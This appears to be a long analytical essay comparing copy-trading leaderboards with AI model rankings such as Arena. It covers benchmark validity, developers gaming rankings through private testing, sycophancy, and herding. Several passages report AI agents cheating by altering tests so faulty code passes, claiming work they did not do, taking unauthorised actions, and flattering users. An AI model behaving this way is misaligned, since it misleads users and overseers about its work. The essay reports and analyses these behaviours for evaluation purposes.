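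More recent evidence shows that AI advice can help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggestion once they see it. The cases were also hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

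Expert users don't always benefit from AI advice, though. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and another in which AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

A larger trial could show whether the results for the general public hold up. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared an AI chatbot with an ordinary web search among 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results appear to be unpublished.

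### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the Oxford trial, connects its results to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Mahdi calls for testing AI systems with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials. MedQA may be a valid test of medical knowledge, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a test of how well a model advises patients.

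Many benchmarks offer little evidence about what they measure. Zhu cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, also led by Bean, which found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

Zhu tested whether the four work-related benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability, and two tests gave different answers. After removing the effect of release date, Zhu found no separate factor shared by the four benchmarks under the rule set in advance. But predictions that allowed for several abilities explained 81% of the differences in scores on those benchmarks, compared with 77% for a single average. The benchmarks seem to reflect mostly general ability, along with some narrower skills that an overall index misses. Zhu notes that neither test shows whether a high score predicts good performance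 in real professional work.

A user should also check whether an index covers their subject. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis runs a health test, HealthBench, and a legal test, Harvey LAB, but counts neither in its headline Intelligence Index. A model can therefore rank first on the index even if it does badly on both tests.

### How the order changes with the quality ranked

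In November 2026, two well-known leaderboards had different leaders. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Arena's text table reflects voters' preferences. On 22 November, it had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502.

The order of Fable and Astra reverses on a third measure. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. One example of cheating is altering a test so that faulty code passes. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable in 4.1%. If everyday work offered the same opportunities to cheat, which it may not, a user who handed over 100 tasks could expect about one case of cheating from Astra and four from Fable.

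Fable may still be the better choice for someone who checks the results, while someone who can't check them may prefer Astra. The gap between the two is small compared with others in the tracker. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, although it was only 29 points behind first place on Arena's text table in November. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such behaviour could carry over to more important work.

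Even the ranking of the same tools can change depending on what the raters see. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.5 came last on every criterion when the experts saw only the text, but when they also saw the citations, Claude Opus 4.8 came last on clinical usefulness, source quality and how easily a reader could verify the answer. A doctor who plans to check the sources would rank the tools differently from one who doesn't.

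### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena added a ranking of agents' conduct, the Alignment Index, on 8 October 2026. It covers failures such as "unauthorized actions, false attribution, and deceptive completion" in real sessions where agents worked for Arena's visitors. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to check a lease and draft a letter to the landlord. On a plain reading of these terms, sending the letter without permission would be an unauthorised action, quoting a clause from elsewhere as part of the lease would be false attribution, and claiming to have read the whole lease after reading one page would be deceptive completion.

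People voting for the better answer could miss all three, because a confident letter with an invented clause may read better than an honest one. The Alignment Index is therefore more useful than the text table to someone who wants an agent to act for them. But it counts only the failures that Arena detects, and successful deceptive completion is hard to detect.

The scores also depend on how Arena defines each quality. Until 30 September, its steerability score for agents measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would have scored 80%, while one that made a single mistake and didn't fix it would have scored zero. Arena now also gives credit for getting things right the first time. On 12 October, it replaced a score for recovering from failed computer commands with one for avoiding failures, and many models' scores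 shifted. Arena updated its definitions again on 18 November.

Good conduct seems to be partly a general trait. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty and avoiding manipulation. It found a general alignment factor, meaning that models that behaved well in some respects tended to behave well in others. An alignment ranking may therefore carry over to new situations, much as an ability ranking does.

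Other rankings measure safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Two days later, Arena published a test of 15 open models that put 735 dangerous requests to agents in a sealed environment. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents complied in an average of about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. These results matter less to someone with an honest question about a pension. However, one finding is relevant to anyone who uses agents. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, which someone reading only its final message could miss.

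### When the better average is worse for one user

A model's value to a particular user depends on what that user asks. If w is the share of a user's questions on each subject and s is the model's accuracy on it, the share it will answer correctly is:

expected accuracy = Σ (w × s)

A leaderboard uses its own weights in place of the user's. Suppose a benchmark has 500 coding questions, 300 general questions and 200 on tenancy law, and two models get these results:

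| Subject | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 80% |
| General | 80% | 80% |
| Tenancy law | 60% | 80% |
| Whole benchmark | 81% | 80% |

Model A ranks higher than Model B, but a tenant who asks only about tenancy law would get wrong answers to 40% of questions from A and 20% from B. Across all three subjects, A is more accurate only for people who ask more than twice as many coding questions as legal ones.

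The cost of a mistake matters too. Suppose a programmer asks 90 coding questions and 10 legal ones. Model A makes 13 mistakes on average (9 in code and 4 in law), while model B makes 20 (18 and 2). If a coding mistake costs $5 and a legal one costs $500, A's mistakes cost $2,045 and B's cost $1,090, even though A is right more often on this programmer's questions.

Separate tables for each field help with part of this problem. Arena's table for software and IT services is based on about 3.1 million votes, and in November Gemini 4 Carbon led it by one point. A software developer could reasonably treat the top two models as equal and choose by price. But even a field table averages over many people. A beginner who needs each step explained and an expert who wants only the command would vote for different answers.

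Models also differ in habits that a ranking by ability doesn't measure. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 855 mental-health answers from each of 27 models and counted how often they told the user to consult a professional. The share ranged from 63.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.7% for Grok 4.3. The very old GPT-3.5 Turbo gave this advice in 93.0% of its answers and the much newer Claude Fable 5 in 79.4%, so the share did not simply rise with ability. The study calls the difference a "house style". Frequent reminders may help someone who is putting off treatment but merely annoy a therapist asking about a patient.

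### Why bad advice is harder to notice than a trading loss

A copier who loses $100 can see the loss in their account the same day and compare it with how the market did, although the loss is little evidence of the leader's skill. But someone who takes an AI model's advice often never learns how the alternative would have turned out.

Users are also less likely to discover bad advice to do nothing than bad advice to act. Suppose a model wrongly tells a tenant not to contest a landlord's deduction from the deposit. The tenant accepts the deduction, and nothing reveals the mistake. If the model had wrongly encouraged the tenant to go to court, the tenant would have lost the case and found out.

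In the Oxford trial, two participants sent similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one answer, so neither could notice the contradiction. A real patient who followed the second answer might not have learned it was wrong until it was too late.

Users can't reliably judge the advice themselves. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Zada and colleagues of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. Expert and non-expert judges agreed with each other on only 34% of the answers. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

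*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that health information on the web is often fragmented and inconsistent, while a chatbot combines it into a coherent reply that fits the user's details. A coherent reply may even remove a useful warning, because someone who finds three websites that disagree knows that the question is uncertain.

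An AI's warmth is also a poor guide to the quality of its advice. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with psychiatric clinicians in simulated consultations. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, and the human experts scored 1.22. But on objective measures of clinical competence, the strongest medical model was about 37 percentage points behind the experts. The best models still got higher ratings than the experts for the treatments they suggested, so a sympathetic answer isn't necessarily a bad one, but a patient can't judge its medical quality from its tone.

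Even honest feedback takes a long time to accumulate. A user needs about 200 checked answers from each model to distinguish one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, with the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they learn the outcome of only one question in ten, they have to ask each model about 2,000 questions. Larger gaps take fewer answers to detect. The tenant in the example above could tell 60% from 80% with about 80 checked answers per model, perhaps by asking about old disputes whose outcomes are already known. Few tenants know of that many disputes, but an advice charity might.

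## How competition for rank changes traders and AI models

Rewards rise steeply near the top of a leaderboard, so traders and AI developers gain from a higher score however they get it. Traders can raise their scores by taking more risk with copiers' money. AI developers can test many versions of a model, train it to please voters, or train it on the test questions. Some of these methods also produce better models, so it is harder to tell when an AI developer has gamed a ranking than when a trader has.

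### Why a share of profits rewards risk

On TraderWagon, a place on the leaderboard page brought a leader far more copiers than an ordinary rise in returns did. A leader ranked just too low for the page had a lot to gain from an exceptional month and much less to lose from a terrible one, because leaders off the page had few copiers.

Commissions add to this incentive. Suppose copiers have committed $100,000 to a leader on TraderWagon's terms, under which the leader receives 10% of their profits and bears none of their losses. The leader can follow a cautious strategy that gains 2%, or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 30% or losing 30%.

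| Strategy | Copiers' result before commission | Leader's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +$2,000 | $200 |
| Gamble, if it wins | +$30,000 | $3,000 |
| Gamble, if it loses | −$30,000 | $0 |
| Gamble, on average | $0 | $1,500 |

On average, the leader earns 7.5 times as much from the gamble as from the cautious strategy. After commission, the copiers gain $1,800 from the cautious strategy and lose an average of $1,500 from the gamble.

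The commission is 10% of the profit or zero, whichever is larger. If profits follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, the average commission is:

0.1 × s / √(2π) ≈ 0.04 × s

A leader with no skill can therefore double their expected commission by doubling the risk.

Leaders who invest their own money in the same strategy have a reason to be careful, but their stake has to be large. In the example, the leader would have to invest $65,000 before the cautious strategy earned them as much on average as the gamble. If the leader also had to cover 10% of copiers' losses, the gamble would earn them nothing on average, and they would prefer the cautious strategy whatever the size of their stake.

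Many hedge funds use a high-water mark, under which a manager who has lost money earns no performance fee until the fund passes its previous peak. This rule works poorly on a platform where leaders can close a losing portfolio and open another. Paying leaders a fee based on the amount of money copying them would stop them from sharing in profits without sharing in losses, but they would still want to rank highly because a high rank attracts copiers.

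### Whether rankings make people take more risk

Experiments suggest that a ranking can lead finance professionals to take more risk even when no money depends on it, seemingly because they value rank itself. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who had fallen behind took more risk when the best performers earned extra money, and also when they were shown a ranking with no money attached. The students responded only to the money.

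Evidence from real funds is less consistent. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, found that mutual funds that were behind at mid-year then increased their risk more than funds that were ahead. But when Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily returns instead of monthly ones, the pattern disappeared. In the Ontario Securities Commission's experiment, the group with a leaderboard traded less than the control group, although trading less doesn't necessarily mean taking less risk. The effect of a ranking probably depends on people's position and whether they still have a chance of reaching the top.

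Having copiers may itself change how a leader trades. Qiu and co-authors found that gaining followers worsened traders' performance and that losing them worsened it further. Regression to the mean could explain the first result, since traders tend to gain followers after a lucky run. It explains the second less easily, because followers tend to leave after bad results, and if those were bad luck, performance should then improve. Perhaps traders who are losing followers take bigger risks to win them back, much like the professionals who had fallen behind in the experiment.

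### Meta's special version of Llama 4

An AI developer can try to climb a leaderboard by entering a model that differs from the one its users get. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who found the model worse than others ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it had released.

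LMArena, as the company was then called, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and adding the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". TechCrunch reported that the released version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. Someone who had chosen Llama 4 for its rank would have received a model that voters liked much less than the one that earned the rank.

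The company has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, requires developers who launch a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. That policy also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can change a model's tone and format) for public models on the site. The updated policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

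### Testing many versions and publishing one score

A developer can also improve its rank by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, Princeton and other institutions, examined this practice using 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. Cohere's own models compete for rank on Arena, which the researchers disclose.

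Arena shows unreleased models to voters under code names such as "goblin" and "jerky". From January to March 2025, the researchers collected conversations from the site and asked the models who had made them. They traced 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

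These counts are estimates, because a model can be wrong about who made it. The researchers also collected their data just before the launch of Llama 4, when Meta had an unusual number of versions to test. Still, other evidence suggests that large developers often had several versions ready. In November 2024, for example, OpenAI took first place from Google's Gemini, and Google regained it the next day with another version.

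Private testing, like a leader's commission, rewards good results without penalizing bad ones. The developer can release a version that does well and advertise its score, while the public never sees the results of versions that do badly. A company with twenty attempts can therefore outrank a company that has a better model but only one attempt.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. LMArena said every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer could test multiple versions. Even if the rule was the same for everyone, only some developers may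 have known how to use it.

LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of models and keep all but the best score private. The April 2026 policy also allows this. Arena gives developers the results of private tests and publishes no scores for versions they never release.

### How much the best of several versions gains

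*The Leaderboard Illusion* became known for the claim in its summary of findings that testing ten model versions could raise a developer's best score by about 100 points. The detailed account of the simulation in the paper's second version gives a gain of only about 50 points from testing 20 model versions.

LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argued that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so the width determined the result. LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real Arena data, in which all the versions were equally good, and the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after each had received 3,000 votes. In the paper's second version, the researchers simulated votes and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to them, which answers part of the objection.

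The two sides mostly disagree about how much the versions differ. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a score due to luck is about 6.3 points. The best of several scores exceeds the average for the same reason that the top trader's return does. The table shows the expected gain both when the versions are equally good and when their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Versions tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if they differ | Part of that gain due to luck |
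|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 39 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

If the versions are equally good, the calculation gives a gain of 14 points from 50 tests, close to LMArena's figure of 11. A gain of 100 points from ten tests would require a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions. The best and worst of the ten would then typically be about 200 points apart, and the best would win 76% of votes against the worst. Ten finalists for the same release are unlikely to differ that much. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is more plausible.

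Most of the gain in the middle column reflects a real preference among voters for the chosen version. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It also points out that new votes after release remove the part of the gain due to luck. But the developer keeps its advantage over a competitor that tested only one version, and the new votes can't show whether the version voters prefer also gives better advice.

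The Cohere researchers also tried the strategy on the live site in March 2025. They submitted the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so a gap of that size was ordinary noise. This is true, and it supports the researchers' point that a developer that may choose which of two noisy scores to publish will choose the higher one. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to luck alone, though their margins were also wide, roughly 20 to 30 points each way.

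In 2025, LMArena planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The broader 2026 policy marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but does not give a number.

### Who gets Arena's data

Developers also learn from private tests what Arena's visitors ask. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every request the site sends to that model. Under the earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena also gave developers up to 20% of the votes from tests of their unreleased models.

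Large developers received most of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. But the paper's two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is over which models count as open.

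The researchers also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 comparisons they collected, while the highest daily share for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was about 3%. Both figures are peaks from small daily samples, so they exaggerate the usual difference. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Under the 2026 policy, Arena usually samples public models evenly, with some adjustments, and reweights the votes so that a model's score doesn't depend on how often it appears. At least 20% of comparisons must involve only public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

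Past requests are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To find out how much a developer could gain from such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of training data. They tested the copies on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena. On ArenaHard, an AI judge compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

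| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, and the MMLU score fell slightly. If voters on the live site had judged the answers the same way, the model's Arena score would have risen by about 200 points.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and that the result is not evidence about Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate almost perfectly with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that hadn't been trained this way, and it could weaken once someone trains for the test. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on Arena's kind of request without gaining general knowledge. It doesn't show that any large developer used the data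 this way, though Bansal and Maini name Google's Gemma models as an example of training on Arena conversations to raise a score.

Models that leave the site stop collecting votes, and their scores can become outdated as visitors' requests change. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one before the mix of tasks changed reordered all four. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

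### Length, style and flattery

Training a model to win votes means training it on whatever voters like, and they like long, well-formatted answers. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), LMSYS added style to the Bradley–Terry model to measure this effect:

log-odds that A wins = gap in strength + effects of length and formatting

Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its competitor's had about a 56% chance of winning, an increase of about 0.25 in log-odds. That advantage is worth about 43 Arena points, more than the 26 points between first and tenth place in November 2026. Headings, lists and bold text had much smaller effects.

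After LMSYS adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later made the adjustment standard on its text table. The adjustment reduces the advantage of padding, but it can penalise answers that are longer because they contain more useful information. It also can't correct for qualities that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and competes with Arena, checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that made up a detail about Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI also reports that Meta's special version of Maverick, when asked the time, replied with bold text, emojis and a list of options but did not answer. The 52% is hard to interpret, because two careful judges will often disagree about answers of similar quality, and Surge AI benefits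 if customers distrust public votes. The invented detail is clearer evidence that an answer can look good to voters while being wrong.

Approval can also reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. An adviser trained on such preferences will tend to tell people that their bad plans are good.

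On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and that this and other changes had together weakened a signal that had kept flattery in check.

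The update had passed OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery then. It was not trying to climb a public leaderboard, but Arena's voters, like the users who clicked thumbs-up, judge answers before they know whether the advice works.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was extreme enough for users to notice and complain. A smaller increase in flattery might have raised the model's ratings without prompting complaints.

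### When a test wears out

Flattery doesn't raise scores on benchmarks with answer keys, but a model trained on the questions can score well without being better at similar ones. Bansal and Maini cite studies in which models did significantly worse on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, than on the originals.

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public code projects. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI had audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. If the test for a leaked problem accepts only one solution, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, and a model that works out a different but equally good fix will fail.

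Tasks where memory helps more than skill make a leaderboard most misleading near the top. When the leading models can solve nearly all the other tasks, the differences in their scores come mainly from these. A developer that wants first place then has to improve on them, and a user who picks the top model may gain nothing on new code.

Private tests prevent most leaks, but the company that keeps the questions secret may also sell services to the developers it ranks. Bansal and Maini tested one way this could bias a ranking, even if nobody cheats. They imagined two evaluation companies that also sell training data, with GPT-4o standing in for the experts at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the other. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers and another copy on 10,000 of Claude's. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies' answers to 805 new requests.

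GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time. The GPT-4o copy led by 7 rating points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was. Human experts may be less biased than AI judges, but a developer could still raise its rank by buying training data from the company that ranks it.

### Arena's customers and its safeguards

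Arena now earns its money largely from the kind of companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a whole year, by June 2026. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service.

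Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Investors had valued it at $1.7 billion in January, when its annualised revenue was $30 million.

Arena has a conflict of interest because developers want high ranks and Arena wants their business. Sacra, an investment research company, says developers can pay to test unreleased versions of their models on Arena's users, through the same platform that produces the public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended a limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time per developer. If such a limit covered paid tests, it would reduce sales of the testing service, which charges by use.

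Arena's customers can benefit even if Arena never alters a vote. A developer that pays for detailed results learns more about what voters like and can train its next model accordingly. That model may then rank higher within the rules, while a competitor that can't afford the service falls behind. None of the published figures show that paying customers score higher than they would otherwise, and the large developers that can pay for more testing would probably rank high anyway.

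Arena has several safeguards. It has published the code that calculates its rankings, releases part of its data, and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. When LMArena announced its first funding, it pledged to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space". The blind vote also protects against favouritism, because Arena's staff don't decide which answer wins.

Blind voting works less well when voters can tell which model wrote an answer. Someone who wants a particular model to win can vote for it however good or bad its answer is, and studies cited in *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that organised voting could change models' rankings. Arena tries to detect bots and suspicious voters and limits how many votes can come from one internet address. These measures make manipulation harder, but outsiders can't easily tell how much still happens.

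Outsiders can use the published code and data to check how Arena turns votes into scores, but they can't check the private tests. They don't know how many unreleased versions the developer of the top model on the public table tried, what those versions scored, or how much the developer paid Arena for help choosing between them.

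## What happens when many people follow the same adviser

When many people follow one adviser, each of them can get a different result than they would as its only follower. Three processes cause this. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. In crowding, copiers' orders move the price against them, so a strategy earns less as more money follows it. In common error, one adviser's mistake affects everyone who relies on it. AI users are exposed mainly to common error. Asking several models protects them less than they might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

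### When earlier choices outweigh a person's own evidence

Suppose customers choose one at a time between two leaders, A and B, one of whom is better. Each customer has a private clue that points to the better leader 70% of the time. Customers can see what earlier customers chose, but not their clues.

The first customer follows their own clue. If the second customer's clue points the other way, the two clues cancel out, and we can assume the second customer follows their own. If both choose A, the third customer can infer that two clues favoured A. Even if the third clue favours B, the odds that A is better are:

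(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.7/0.3

That is a 70% chance, so the third customer sensibly chooses A. The third would have chosen A with either clue, so the fourth customer learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after, so they all choose A.

The first two customers' clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again with the next two customers. The cascade settles on the better leader with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. A customer's own clue is right only 70% of the time, so following the crowd is reasonable. But the probability stays at 84% however many people join, and a leader with 1,000 copiers may have been chosen on two people's evidence. If 25 customers had instead written down their clues privately, the majority would have been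 right about 98% of the time.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) trace this theory to two papers from 1992 and explain why a moving price can prevent a cascade. Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100 and starts at $50. After two purchases, the price rises to about $84 because it reflects the buyers' clues. An investor whose own clue points to $0 now values the asset at $70, so they sell, and the sale reveals their clue to everyone else.

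Leaderboards have no price that rises with demand. TraderWagon's leaders took 10% of profits whether they had two copiers or 200, and an AI model doesn't become more expensive because many people choose it. Rankings by popularity, such as Bybit's or OpenRouter's, are therefore vulnerable to cascades. Arena's blind votes are less vulnerable because voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can't favor the popular one.

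### Better individuals, worse crowds

Seeing other people's answers can make each person more accurate but their average less accurate. Washington University in St. Louis describes a study of Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. The users' consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when they couldn't see each other's estimates, but nearly 57% of the time when they could. Individual forecasts, however, were more accurate when users could see the others.

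An invented example shows how following one person can make individuals more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose 100 people estimate a number, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. Their average has a typical error of about 1. Now suppose the first person publishes an estimate and the others each move halfway towards it. Each of those 99 people now has a typical error of about 7, because they are averaging two estimates. But they also share half of the first person's error, which doesn't cancel out across the crowd, so the typical error of the crowd's average rises to about 5.

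A person who wants one good answer should therefore look at what others think, while someone who wants to use the crowd's average should collect everyone's answers before showing them to anyone. Copy trading platforms mostly show people what others have chosen before they choose, by displaying the number of copiers beside each leader.

### Herding among social traders

Lu analysed 87.5 million trades made on eToro from August 2011 to December 2013 and found that about 70 million were copies of another user's trades. The number of trades therefore greatly overstates the number of separate judgements behind them. Few users both copied trades and made their own.

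Popularity also helped leaders attract more copiers. Lu's models predicted whether a leader would gain or lose copiers on a given day with roughly 80% to 90% accuracy. Useful predictors included the leader's popularity rank, recent maximum gains, and how well existing copiers had done. This fits Kromidha and Li's finding that gaining copiers on Ayondo led to gaining more.

Such records can't show whether people followed each other or independently reacted to the same news. Hansen and Lee note that economists call the second case "spurious herding". If a leader makes 40% in a week and 500 people start copying, each of them may have looked only at the return. A platform that hides the number of copiers to reduce herding would affect only the people who look at that number.

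Following others can still help. *Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012) found that social trades on a currency platform generally outperformed individual ones, and that social influence was especially important in uncertain periods. Pentland argues in *Beyond the Echo Chamber* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) that imitation improves decisions only while group members have diverse strategies. Lu cites a finding from this research that traders with the right balance of ideas raised their returns by up to 30%. Lu's own results for users who followed several leaders, described earlier, were more modest.

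### When copiers' money spoils the strategy

A trader can be skilled and still bring no benefit to the next copier, because a good strategy works only on a limited amount of money. The economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green made this argument about mutual funds in 2004. A trader who finds an underpriced share can buy $10,000 worth at the current price, but an order for $10 million pushes the price up before the order is filled.

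A simple version of their argument treats this cost as rising steadily with the money invested:

copiers' return above the market = g − c × M − f

Here g is the strategy's return on a small sum, M is the money following it in millions of dollars, c is the return lost for each extra million, and f is the leader's fee. Suppose g is 12% a year, c is one percentage point and f is 2%.

| Money following the leader | Copiers' return above the market |
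|---|---|
| $1 million | 9% |
| $5 million | 5% |
| $10 million | 0% |
| $15 million | −5% |

If customers can judge the leader's skill, they keep adding money until they no longer expect to beat the market, which happens at $10 million. A less skilled leader who earns 7% on small sums would attract only $5 million before copiers' returns fell to the market's. The better leader collects twice as much in fees, but both sets of copiers get the same return. In this theory, skill determines how much money a leader attracts, and the leader gets the benefit.

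Crowding, as well as luck, could explain why top traders' results fade. Lucky results should fade even if nobody copies the trader, while crowding should affect only traders with many copiers, in markets where the copiers' orders are large enough to move prices.

Luck is the better explanation for most of the portfolios described earlier. A full TraderWagon portfolio, with 200 copiers, typically held at most about $400,000 of their money. Tenfold leverage would raise that to about $4 million, which is still small next to the bitcoin futures market. The most traded instrument in Lu's data was the euro against the dollar, another market far too large for copiers to move. Crowding is more likely in little-known coins and the shares of small companies.

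Berk and Green also assume that investors stop adding money once the advantage is gone. Copiers who choose by last month's return won't know when that happens, because the leader earned that return when less money was following. They could easily push the total to $15 million and lose money even though the trader is skilled.

In a small market, the order of trades creates a further problem, because a leader could profit from having copiers without any ability to predict prices. Suppose a leader buys a coin at $1.00 and the copiers' orders then push the price to $1.04, with the copiers paying $1.02 on average. If the leader sells first at about $1.04 and the copiers' sales bring the price back down to $1.00, the leader gains about 4% and the copiers lose money.

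### How often AI models make the same mistakes

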